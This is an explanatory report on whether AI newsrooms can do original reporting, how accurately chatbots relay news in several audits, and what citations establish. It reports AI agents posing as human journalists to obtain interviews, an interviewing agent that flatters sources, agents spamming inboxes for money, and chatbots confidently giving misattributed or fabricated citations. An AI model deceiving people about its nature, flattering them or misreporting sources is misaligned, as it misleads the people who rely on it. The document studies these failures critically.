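RuntimeWire's agents sometimes do a reporter's job and find things that nobody has reported. Merket, their human editor, told WIRED that they had turned up a few scoops about startups by trawling company websites. He later retracted the stories because the companies asked him to, as a favour from one founder to another. He didn't think the stories were inaccurate.

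Reporting can be original even when the information was on a public website, because a fact can be public for years before anyone learns it. Kessler (2026), in *We're Putting Our Reputations on the Line*, describes many important records as "technically public but practically inaccessible". On January 30, 2026, the US Justice Department released about 3 million pages of files related to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Reading them at a page a minute, eight hours a day, would take one person 17 years.

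The New York Times built a tool to search these files. *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that more than 100 of the paper's journalists asked it about 4,500 questions between February and mid-June, and that it contributed to at least 20 published stories. One filter finds pages that the government released more than once with different parts blacked out, so a reporter may be able to read in one copy what officials hid in another. The tool also compares its findings with the paper's archive and headlines from other outlets, which helps reporters see whether a finding is new.

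The agents don't write the stories, and many of their leads failed when reporters checked them against the original documents. The Times's staff say this shows their verification standard is working, and it also shows that reporters can't rely on the tool alone. But a lead can fail because the AI misread a page or because the page was unimportant, and only misreadings count against the tool.

Kessler, a former *Washington Post* fact-checker, divides the work similarly at his new publication, Sourcebase News. Its software searches large collections of documents and links each answer to the originals. Marilyn Thompson, a veteran investigative reporter, used it to find a little-noticed FBI investigation into threats against Epstein's victims. Most people would call that original reporting, and the software did much of the work of finding the investigation.

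Finding a document doesn't establish that its contents are true. Kessler points out that even a sworn deposition can contain a lie. RuntimeWire published a long scoop, with excerpts from a lawsuit, about an Apple engineer who says he lost his job after refusing to send customers' device IDs to AT&T. An agent can summarise such a lawsuit accurately and still have only one side of the dispute.

Official notices are easier for AI systems to report. An AI agent called Walter has published thousands of articles for the website Alaska News. Marketplace's *Behind the screens* (2026) mentions one about a new summer sales tax in Juneau and another about a man ticketed for killing a bull moose out of season. Both probably came straight from official announcements. If no human reporter would have covered the moose case, Walter gave readers news they would otherwise have missed, but state troopers discovered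 the offense.

### Instruments and eyewitnesses

Software was turning instrument readings into news long before AI-run newsrooms existed. For more than a decade, a *Los Angeles Times* program called Quakebot has turned automated alerts from the US Geological Survey into short articles. When an earthquake woke Quakebot's programmer in March 2014, he found an article waiting on his computer and pressed "publish". The article was online within about three minutes of the earthquake.

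Quakebot on its own only relays what the U.S. Geological Survey sends it. But if the seismometers, the Survey's computers and Quakebot count as a single system, that system detected an earthquake that was not yet on the public record and drafted the report without any reporter asking a question. The blanket claim that machines can't do original reporting was therefore already doubtful in 2014.

In June 2017, Quakebot reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara that had actually happened in 1925. Scientists had been revising the old earthquake's location, and the Survey's system sent out an alert with the wrong year. Quakebot received the Survey's alerts in real time but had no independent way to check them, whereas anyone in Santa Barbara could have noticed that the ground wasn't shaking.

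To report on an event that instruments don't measure, an AI system needs a camera, a microphone or a transcript. Some public meetings already provide enough material for a draft. The Tucson Daily Brief in Arizona uses what its founder, Nicholas De Leon, calls a "live AI reporter" to draft articles about town halls. He told the Reuters Institute that the drafts are about 90% ready for publication, and he edits and fact-checks each one. The remaining work could be anything from fixing commas to correcting the outcome of a vote.

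Following an event remotely also makes the newsroom dependent on whoever controls the feed. If the conference had switched off its captions, Merket's agents would have had nothing to work with, while a reporter in the room could have kept listening and then approached the speaker in the corridor. Dakota Carrasco, who runs an AI newsroom called The Dissent in his spare time, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that he would want a person to get video of meetings and protests. His agents now rely heavily on what other people have seen. Halfway through, their article about a local soccer team's championship credits a Mission Local reporter who has covered the team's games and practices for years, but a casual reader might think someone from The Dissent had been there.

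Agents could also pay people to go and look. Neylon's *AI agents tried to assign me reporting tasks* (2026) describes agents on a platform called iLands that tried to give her reporting assignments. These agents have to earn real money to keep running. If an agent sent a human reporter to a protest, the reporter would be the witness. But an editor who sends a reporter to a protest doesn't see it either, and people still count the newspaper's story as original reporting.

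### Getting people to talk

AI agents can now contact sources by email and spoken conversation, but getting an answer is harder. An agent called Winnie applied for a freelance job with Pete Pachal, who runs a newsletter about AI and the media, and offered to interview people for case studies. According to the status report that Pachal (2026) cites in *The bots can write. Nobody will talk*, Winnie had sent 113 emails to 63 organisations. Its only reply came from Pachal himself, and it had done no interviews.

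This sample is small and has no comparison group. Even if one organisation in fifty were willing to talk to an agent, there would be about a 28% chance of all 63 requests failing. An unknown human freelancer who wrote to 63 strangers might not do much better.

An agent can respond to failure by sending more emails because they take almost no effort to send, but that is also one reason people ignore them. Pachal asks why anyone would spend time on a request that the agent's owner didn't think was worth their own time. Koebler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that agents from iLands have been doing useless tasks and then begging for money. Each unwanted message probably makes its recipient less likely to answer the next agent, even one with a good reason for asking.

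Amanda Hoover, a reporter at Business Insider, built an agent with software from the voice company ElevenLabs and used it to conduct live virtual interviews, disclosing what it was and why she was using it. Pachal explains that people agreed as a favour to Hoover, because they knew her and the point was to experiment with AI. In the interviews, the agent flattered people and skipped follow-up questions. Those were failures of ability that better software could fix. Winnie never got far enough for anyone to learn whether it could interview.

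Having an agent interview sources who think it is human is one way to separate its ability from its access. The Wire by Acutus, a news site, appears to have tried this. Johnston investigated the site in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* after an advocacy group's general counsel received an email from a "Michael Chen", who wanted comments on a Tennessee AI bill and offered only a written Q&A. Johnston could find no such reporter. The site's publicly visible code had a place to enter questions for an "AI interviewer" and a message that "interviews submitted by the agent will appear here for review".

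Johnston concluded that Chen was almost certainly an agent. He also found that many of the site's quotations came from older web pages, but at least one came from a real exchange. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with Acutus, which he described as the work of independent journalists. Johnston suspects that a political group with ties to OpenAI's president paid for the site. Landymore calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*.

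If Johnston is right about the code, an agent can get usable comments from an expert who believes he is helping human journalists. That suggests Winnie's problem was at least partly access. The comparison is rough, because nobody outside Acutus knows how many people ignored "Michael Chen", and a professor risks little by talking about his own research.

Sources whose job is to answer questions may not mind talking to a machine. In July 2026 Robert Briseño, a spokesman for the city of Vallejo in California, emailed The Dissent's Devon Park about a mistake in an article on graffiti removal. Park replied the same day that the story was fixed, asked for details of the programme's funding and offered to get on a call. Briseño learned only later, from Carrasco, that Park was an AI agent. He was largely unbothered, according to Mission Local.

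### Judging whether they are truthful

Briseño presumably told The Dissent the truth about graffiti. A reporter must also be able to deal with a spokesman who doesn't, and there is little evidence on how well AI agents can do this. Human reporters may not be very good at spotting lies, but they do better when they check how a source knows something.

Agents should be good at part of that work, such as comparing what a head teacher says today with the laboratory's letter and everything she has said in public meetings. But an agent also has to ask follow-up questions, and Hoover's agent skipped them. An interviewer that flatters its sources is especially ill-suited to finding out that one of them is lying.

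Somebody also has to act on the doubts. Acutus used an automated reviewer, whose overall verdict on 42 of the site's 94 articles was that they needed revision. The site published all 42 anyway. Johnston found that resolving the reviewer's objections typically took 44 seconds in total, and the site published the article 10 seconds later. Redazione Zero's verifiers can stop an article, which gives them more power than *Rolling Stone*'s fact-checker had.

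### Keeping a promise to a source

Suppose the caretaker knows that the head teacher hid the laboratory's letter, and expects to lose his job if she learns that he talked. He will want a promise of confidentiality. In 2005 Judith Miller of *The New York Times* spent 85 days in jail for refusing to testify about a source. A language model can say "I won't tell anyone", but its operator can usually read the logs, and a court may be able to order the operator to hand them over. The agent can't refuse on the caretaker's behalf. The promise can protect him only if someone who controls the logs makes it and is willing to keep it.

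The caretaker might also look at how these newsrooms have behaved. Merket retracted stories as a favour to the companies they were about, so an employee with damaging information about a startup could reasonably wonder whose side he would take. Acutus published an article about an AI safety advocate and said it had asked his consulting firm's clients whether they would keep working with him. None would comment, but the article added that one had "privately indicated" that it no longer worked with him. Johnston asks whether the agent had respected the difference between on and off the record.

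A more capable model would ask better questions, but that alone would not solve these problems, because the reporting would still depend on whether the caretaker agrees to talk and what the operator does with the logs.

### Whether sources will change their minds

If people refuse to confide in agents because of custom, the custom could change, though Pachal told WIRED that he thinks winning a source's trust will be "human-only". People already send secrets to newspapers through tip lines and encrypted forms without knowing who will read them. They trust the newspaper, which has lawyers and a history of protecting sources. If a newspaper like that put an agent on its tip line and promised to guard the logs, some sources might accept that, and a few might find it easier to tell something embarrassing to a machine than to a person.

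Ingram compares the debate about AI newsrooms to the earlier one about whether bloggers were journalists. Jay Rosen declared the earlier debate over after bloggers produced some of the most vivid reporting on the 2004 tsunami. Good work may win over sceptics of AI newsrooms too, but bloggers had an advantage over AI systems because they could witness events in person.

People could also become more wary of AI reporters. In experiments that Pachal describes, people trusted work less when they learned that AI was involved, so agents lose trust when they disclose what they are. If more sites send out reporters like "Michael Chen", experts will start asking strangers to prove that they are human, and agents that introduce themselves truthfully may get even fewer answers.

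AI systems can do some original reporting. They can find unreported facts in records, and automated systems have drafted news from instrument readings for years. They can also question people who are willing to answer, though not yet very well. They still can't do most reporting that depends on a reluctant source, and they can't cover events that nobody has streamed or recorded unless a person goes to look.

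An AI-run newsroom that heard about the lead in the school's water could draft a public-records request for the laboratory's letter, as the New York Times's agents already do for its reporters. It could also phone the head teacher for her side of the story, but it would have to pay someone to collect a water sample from the tap. The caretaker would probably want to know who else was listening to any conversation with it.

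## How accurately do AI systems relay what others have reported?

Once a newspaper has published its story about the lead in the school's water, many people will hear about it from a chatbot. The chatbot has to find the article, repeat it correctly, and include any corrections the newspaper has made since, but it doesn't have to gain the caretaker's trust. Several organisations have tested chatbots on this kind of work and reported headline failure rates from 7% to 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in what they asked and what they counted as a failure.

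### Before and after a fact-check

For its October 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

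The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes gave an old figure or policy as the current one, and several presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a chatbot gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Twenty-two questions are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they show what kinds of error to look for.

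In August 2026, Full Fact published a test that helps show where correct answers come from. Starting in February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before their article came out, then again afterwards. In five months they listed 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Most involved pictures or footage. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model all accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window.

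Once Full Fact has published an article on a claim, a chatbot can look up the answer instead of having to work it out from other sources. If the chatbot changes from a wrong answer to a right one and cites the new article, Full Fact probably did the checking and the chatbot relayed the result. Grok had accepted as real an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances that belonged to a Jewish charity, and one Gemini model had wrongly claimed that Katie Hopkins confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Both later gave correct answers that referred to Full Fact's articles.

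Published fact-checks didn't always correct AI systems' answers. Full Fact's article on an AI-generated image of Earth, purportedly from the Artemis II space mission, led Grok to the right answer, but two Gemini models still called the image real. Grok also withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

Some of the fall from 33 errors to six could be chance. If a chatbot gets a random 20 out of every 100 questions wrong, and testers ask it those 20 again, it will get about 16 right without any help. Other news outlets may also have exposed some of the fakes in the meantime. Full Fact could measure both effects by asking each question twice before publishing, and by holding back a random selection of articles for a few days. The answers that cite Full Fact are better evidence than the totals, although a cited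 source is not always the one that produced the answer. Full Fact also did not say how many questions it asked altogether, so nobody can turn the 39 errors into a rate.

OpenAI objected that the testers had used a developer channel instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. A system that can't open an image can hardly be expected to recognise it, but it could still say that it hadn't seen it. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date, and that its public website "consistently debunked" the same claims in its own retest. But that retest came after Full Fact had contacted Google, when Full Fact's articles were presumably already online, so it can't show how the newer models would have done before the articles were published.

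Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers compared how AI models responded to different false narratives. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that models rejected these narratives 93% of the time if at least one certified fact-checker had addressed them, and 76% of the time if none had. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that are spreading widely, so reporters may also have written more about those claims, which could explain part of the gap. Models often rejected even the claims that no fact-checker had examined, perhaps because those claims were implausible or conflicted with ordinary news coverage.

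Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a larger effect from changing only the evidence. Researchers asked models to judge claims with and without a curated set of evidence. The best setup scored 0.90 with the evidence and 0.27 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers concluded that the models were limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their reasoning. When the models searched for themselves, they cited PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, most often.

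### Chatbots against search engines

Unlike most audits, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) shows what a user would have found without a chatbot. The US broadcaster worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, on 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. For each narrative they wrote a neutral question and a leading one that took the falsehood for granted, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with internet access and four search engines.

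The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time and did not challenge them at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%). The search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%), meaning that every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically.

This is good evidence that chatbots are no worse than search for such questions, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. All 300 results depend on the same 15 narratives. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which few NPR readers are likely to use. The two measures also differ, because a search engine passed if one relevant link was sound, even if the user had to scroll past several bad ones to reach it.

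NPR was similarly lenient to chatbots. About a sixth of their answers were neither clear debunkings nor complete failures. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*. The claim actually came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had published no such story. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation. Wack told NPR that such a caveat is better than nothing, but doubted that it does much good after several paragraphs of disinformation.

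The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and usually failed. After NPR sent Microsoft the failed questions, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. That protects anyone who asks those questions again, but doesn't show that Bing would handle a new falsehood any better.

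NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 narratives, so NPR's test resembles the second half of Full Fact's comparison more than the first. A chatbot that handles a falsehood well after researchers have exposed it may do much worse in the first hours after the falsehood appears online.

What users learn from a chatbot matters as much as the text it writes. In an experiment reported in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people who researched political issues with a chatbot improved their knowledge by almost exactly as much as people who used a search engine.

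### Three audits and a disputed common failure

Other audits have used more hostile questions. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (The Media Online), argues that three of them all found that chatbots reject openly malicious requests but give in to subtler ones.

The Norwegian company Factiverse and its partner Revontulet tested how chatbots discuss the terrorist attacks of 22 July 2011, which killed 77 people in Norway. According to Resilience Media (2026), they ran 208 prompts, half in Norwegian and half in English, on nine chatbots and got 5,616 responses, which works out to three runs of each prompt per chatbot. Two AI models graded each response against a criterion written for its prompt. Jordaan reports that the chatbots got the facts right but often framed them badly. They condemned the violence, then made the ideology behind it sound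 respectable, a pattern the researchers named "Reject, then Launder". Some chatbots that refused to write an extremist slogan would translate one. Whether a response makes an ideology sound respectable is partly a matter of opinion, and the two AI graders may share a bias.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, measured how often chatbots cite Russian state-attributed sources. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, reports that four chatbots cited such sources in almost a fifth of their answers about the war in Ukraine. The researchers used 300 prompts in five languages, on topics such as peace talks and war crimes, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. Desmarais (2025), in *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds*, notes that these sources appeared more often when the wording was biased or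 malicious, which supports Jordaan's point about wording. But an answer can cite a state broadcaster to show what the Kremlin says without endorsing it. NPR also later found that chatbots and search engines led users to state-aligned sites at largely similar rates.

The third audit counts repeated falsehoods but doesn't measure framing. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 on ten false claims from the news and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) explains that NewsGuard asks about each claim in three ways: neutrally, with a leading question, and with a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The malicious third of the prompts is a fair test of how easily propagandists could use a chatbot, but it provides little evidence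 of what happens when an ordinary reader asks an honest question.

NewsGuard's scores also vary too much to show a trend over a few months. In NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the failure rate fell from 40% in June to 25% in July. The chatbots can't have improved that much in a month, so the drop probably had more to do with which claims were tested. July's 25% also included 5% non-answers, so January's 28% should be compared with the 20% that were repeated falsehoods. Individual chatbots' scores vary even more. The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated false ones almost half the time a year later.

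### The largest earlier baseline

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger study with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions. Their journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers. The main results come from 2,709 answers to 30 questions that every broadcaster asked.

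The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included claims that the cited page didn't support and answers with no sources. Inaccuracy followed at 20% and missing context at 14%.

Excluding Gemini lowers the share of answers with any significant issue from 45% to about 34%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while none of the other three assistants exceeded 24%. All four had similar rates of accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

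OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models behind these answers, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the 45% figure describes the assistants of mid-2025. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with a significant issue had already fallen to 37%, from 51% about six months earlier. This comparison may understate the progress, because the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones. But the first round included only 362 answers and the second only 237, and ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement in accuracy.

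### Who is asking, and what counts as wrong

Broadcasters have a stake in how AI assistants are judged, because the assistants compete with them for readers and use their work. In its report, the EBU asks for more control over how AI companies use publishers' content, more prominent links to it, and attention from regulators. A high error rate supports all three requests. The journalists were also partly judging how assistants had treated their own employers' articles, which may have made them stricter about nuance.

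Many of the errors are beyond dispute, though, even for readers who don't trust a broadcaster's judgement. For example, an assistant named the wrong pope. News organisations also publish results that favour chatbots. NPR, which took part in the EBU study, reported a year later that chatbots had outperformed search engines. The AI companies that dispute these audits have interests of their own, and the EBU has asked them to publish regular results for each language and market.

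An audit's result probably depends more on the choice of questions than on the choice of judges. The EBU's journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Changing the mix of questions could produce almost any result between those figures. Google similarly complained that NPR's questions were rare. But people may ask rare questions when they have come across a strange claim and want to know if it is true.

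Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring rules. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* announced a test of four chatbots with 3,136 prompts and reported a 90% chance that an answer about the US midterm elections would be materially flawed. Forum AI counted partisan lean and poor sources as well as errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) puts the figure for factual errors alone at nearly 36%.

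| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| NPR, July 2026 | No challenge to the false narrative | 7% |
| NPR, July 2026 | Anything less than a clear debunking | about 25% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Repeating the false claim | over 28% |
| Bloomberg Government on NewsBench, election questions | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, election questions | An error, partisan lean or a poor source | 90% |
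| EBU, mid-2025 | At least one significant issue | 45% |
| EBU, mid-2025 | Any issue, however small | 81% |

Studies also differ in which versions of an assistant they test. The EBU chose free assistants because most people use them. That is reasonable for a study of what the public sees, but it tells subscribers less about the best model. Full Fact used named Gemini models through a developer channel, so other researchers know what it tested, but Google could object that few people use Gemini that way. Testers can avoid some of this dispute by running the same questions through the free app, the paid app and the developer channel.

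Hardly any audit scores journalists by the same rules. People cited in newspaper stories have found errors in roughly half of them, but this isn't directly comparable to the EBU's results. Those people were judging long articles about events they knew at first hand, whereas the EBU's journalists checked short answers against published sources. A fair comparison would give reporters the same questions, the same search tools and perhaps ten minutes for each answer. Judges would then score the human and machine answers without knowing which were which. Without such a comparison, the audits can show that chatbots make many mistakes, but they can't show whether a journalist working quickly would make fewer.

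### What better models can fix

Some of the assistants' factual errors were plain misreadings. When the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked how Trump had calculated his tariffs, Gemini answered that those on Canada and Mexico covered goods related to fentanyl. According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Gemini had found the right page, so more searching would not have helped, but a model that read more carefully would have answered correctly.

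The EBU's journalists found significant problems with quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations. Perplexity reworded a trade union leader's remark about pay cuts but kept the quotation marks. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with words that the cited article attributed to his economy minister. Simple software could catch the first error by searching the article for the exact words, but catching the second requires working out who was speaking. Meta AI's mistake about *Le Point* is harder to catch because the video named the magazine as its source. The system would have to search the magazine's archive and find no such story.

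AI systems usually need better judgement to avoid leaving out important context. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a comedy segment from Radio France without mentioning that it was satire. The UK errors that Full Fact found are subtler. A web page about the rules in England may have no reason to mention Scotland, so a system could relay it perfectly and still mislead a reader in Glasgow. A better model would search again to check whether the rules differ in Scotland. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that chatbots usually improve if users ask them to look at the evidence a second time, which suggests that some errors come from stopping too early.

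### What needs a live route

Outdated answers are a different problem, because a model can get news from after its training only through live access to outside sources. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him.

A model with live access to sources can still use them badly. Copilot's answer gave the date of Francis's death and still called him the current pope. Copilot also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a 2006 article. In both cases the system had the date it needed but failed to draw the obvious conclusion, which a better model should be able to draw.

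Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) most clearly measures what search can achieve. Over 14 days in February 2026, researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day reports by six regional BBC News services and put them to six chatbots. The questions asked for details such as exact figures and named sources, which no model could have learned in training. The best chatbots got about 95% right.

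The researchers then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39% of them, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in another 33% it had answered from a different source on a similar topic. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The figure in the BBC's Hindi article was 7%, but a chatbot answered 10% because it had found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10–12%. Accuracy on questions from the Hindi service averaged 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. The models read Hindi well, so a better search index would help Hindi speakers more than a more intelligent model would.

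These scores probably overstate the accuracy users would get in practice. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to answer without a list of options. It fell much further when the researchers added a small false detail to the questions. Grok 4 still got 70% right, but GPT-5 got only 19%. Noticing the false detail didn't guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of those questions correctly, while Grok noticed fewer and did better because its searches often found the right facts anyway. Newer models have replaced the ones in this test and may be harder to mislead.

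Searching published text can't supply a fact that nobody has published. Before Full Fact's articles came out, a chatbot might have had to find the original footage or compare the buildings with street photographs to identify a fire in a misleading video. A system with the right image tools could do some of that, but it would then be checking the facts itself instead of relaying a fact-checker's findings.

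Even an official page can be wrong. Full Fact's *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure* (2026) reports that Stirling Council's website gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers in catered accommodation as £8.86. The correct figure had been £9.95 for more than a year, since June 2025. A chatbot that quoted the council's page exactly would have cited an apparently authoritative source and still told an asylum seeker the wrong amount.

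## What must provenance show?

Provenance is the record of where a claim or file came from and what happened to it on the way. A link is its simplest form. If a chatbot links to Stirling Council's page, a reader can see where the wrong asylum allowance came from and ask the council to correct it. But the link doesn't show that the figure is right, though readers can easily take it as proof.

### Five things a citation can establish

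Suppose a chatbot says that water from the kitchen tap at a primary school contained 18 micrograms of lead per litre, and gives a source. The citation could establish any of five things. Each of the first four examples below passes the test in its own row but fails the one in the next.

| What the citation establishes | Example |
|---|---|
| The source exists | The link opens a real newspaper article about the school's new kitchen, which doesn't mention lead. |
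| The source says what the sentence says (a supported citation) | The article gives the figure of 18 micrograms, but the chatbot got it from a forum post and then looked for a respectable page that agreed. |
| The source led the system to the claim (a faithful citation) | The chatbot did get the figure from the page it cites, but that page is a website's rewrite of a newspaper story. Nobody at the website had seen a test result. |
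| The source had its own access to the fact | The chatbot got the figure from the laboratory's letter to the school. It also cites a council inspector who took a separate sample, but the same faulty instrument measured both. |
| The source is independent of the other sources cited | The inspector sent the sample to a different laboratory, which found about the same amount of lead. |

Anyone who can open the page can check whether it supports the sentence. Checking faithfulness requires access to the system, and checking the last two rows requires finding out how the source got its information. A citation can fail one test and still pass a later one. For example, a chatbot could attach the laboratory's letter to a figure it had taken from a forum.

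### Whether the source exists

In February 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. As Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* explains, they randomly picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers and took an excerpt from each article. They gave every excerpt to every tool, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

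The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Grok 3 gave links to error pages for 154 of the 200 queries.

These results don't mean that 60% of the citations in ordinary chatbot answers were wrong. People rarely paste in a paragraph and ask who published it. Some publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and the researchers expected a tool to decline in those cases. That is reasonable, but it made the study partly a test of whether the tools would admit ignorance. The researchers also ran each query only once.

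Later studies used different tasks and found far fewer invented links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked links from ten models and agents of 2024 and 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the links failed to open and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Those pages probably never existed, though the archive is incomplete and may have missed some real ones. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that only 1% to 2% of citations were invented.

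The improvement probably comes partly from systems now copying web addresses from search results instead of composing them from memory. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) repeatedly sent 651 questions to a small OpenAI model with web search, and all 22,315 links the model cited had appeared in its search results.

Software can catch most of the remaining dead links. Rao and colleagues gave models a tool that tests each address before they finish an answer, and the share of GPT-5.1's links that failed to open fell from 16% to 0.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the same tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

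A working link can still lead to the wrong document, and a tool that tests only whether the page opens would miss the error. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) therefore counts a citation as fabricated if its identifier belongs to a different real work from the one the citation describes.

### Whether the source supports the sentence

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard for support called "attributable to identified sources". A sentence meets the standard if an ordinary reader would accept it with "According to this source" in front.

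Their main example is a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album in which a system says, "he was 25 years old". A checker first has to spell out what this means in context, which is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A Wikipedia passage gives his birth date as February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968. It doesn't give his age, but a reader can work it out, so the passage supports the sentence.

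Other cases depend on what the reader already knows. A passage that gives the running times of three films supports a total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that those films make up the trilogy. The standard also deliberately excludes the quality of the source, so Stirling Council's page counted as full support for the wrong allowance.

Researchers use two measures of how well citations support an answer. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentences they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims whose citations support them. Suppose an answer makes 10 claims and has 12 citations. If nine of the citations support their sentences, and eight of the claims are supported, precision is 9/12, or 75%, and recall is 8/10, or 80%. Judging an answer requires both measures, because a system could get perfect precision by citing a source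 only for its safest sentence, or high recall by attaching every source to every sentence.

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter form of recall called citation thoroughness. This is the share of all correct pairings of a statement with a listed source that the answer actually cites. In the paper's worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, but ten correct pairings were available, so its thoroughness is 40%. This seems harsh, since a reader with one good source for a statement may not need two more.

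A study in August 2025 put 303 questions to public search tools and deep research agents, which search many pages and write long reports. GPT-5's citations were accurate 79% of the time in deep research mode but only 31% of the time with ordinary web search, so citation accuracy can differ widely even between one company's products.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked separately whether links worked, whether the pages were relevant, and whether they supported the claims. They tested 14 models on research questions, and these four show the pattern:

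| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

GPT-5.4's links nearly always led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the claim less than half the time. More searching made this worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. They suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

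Some of these failures may come from the method. If a paragraph had a single citation at the end, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, so a citation meant only for the last sentence could fail for not supporting the first. The model that judged relevance was also given only 5,000 characters of each page. If the model that judged support had the same limit, it would have missed any evidence further down.

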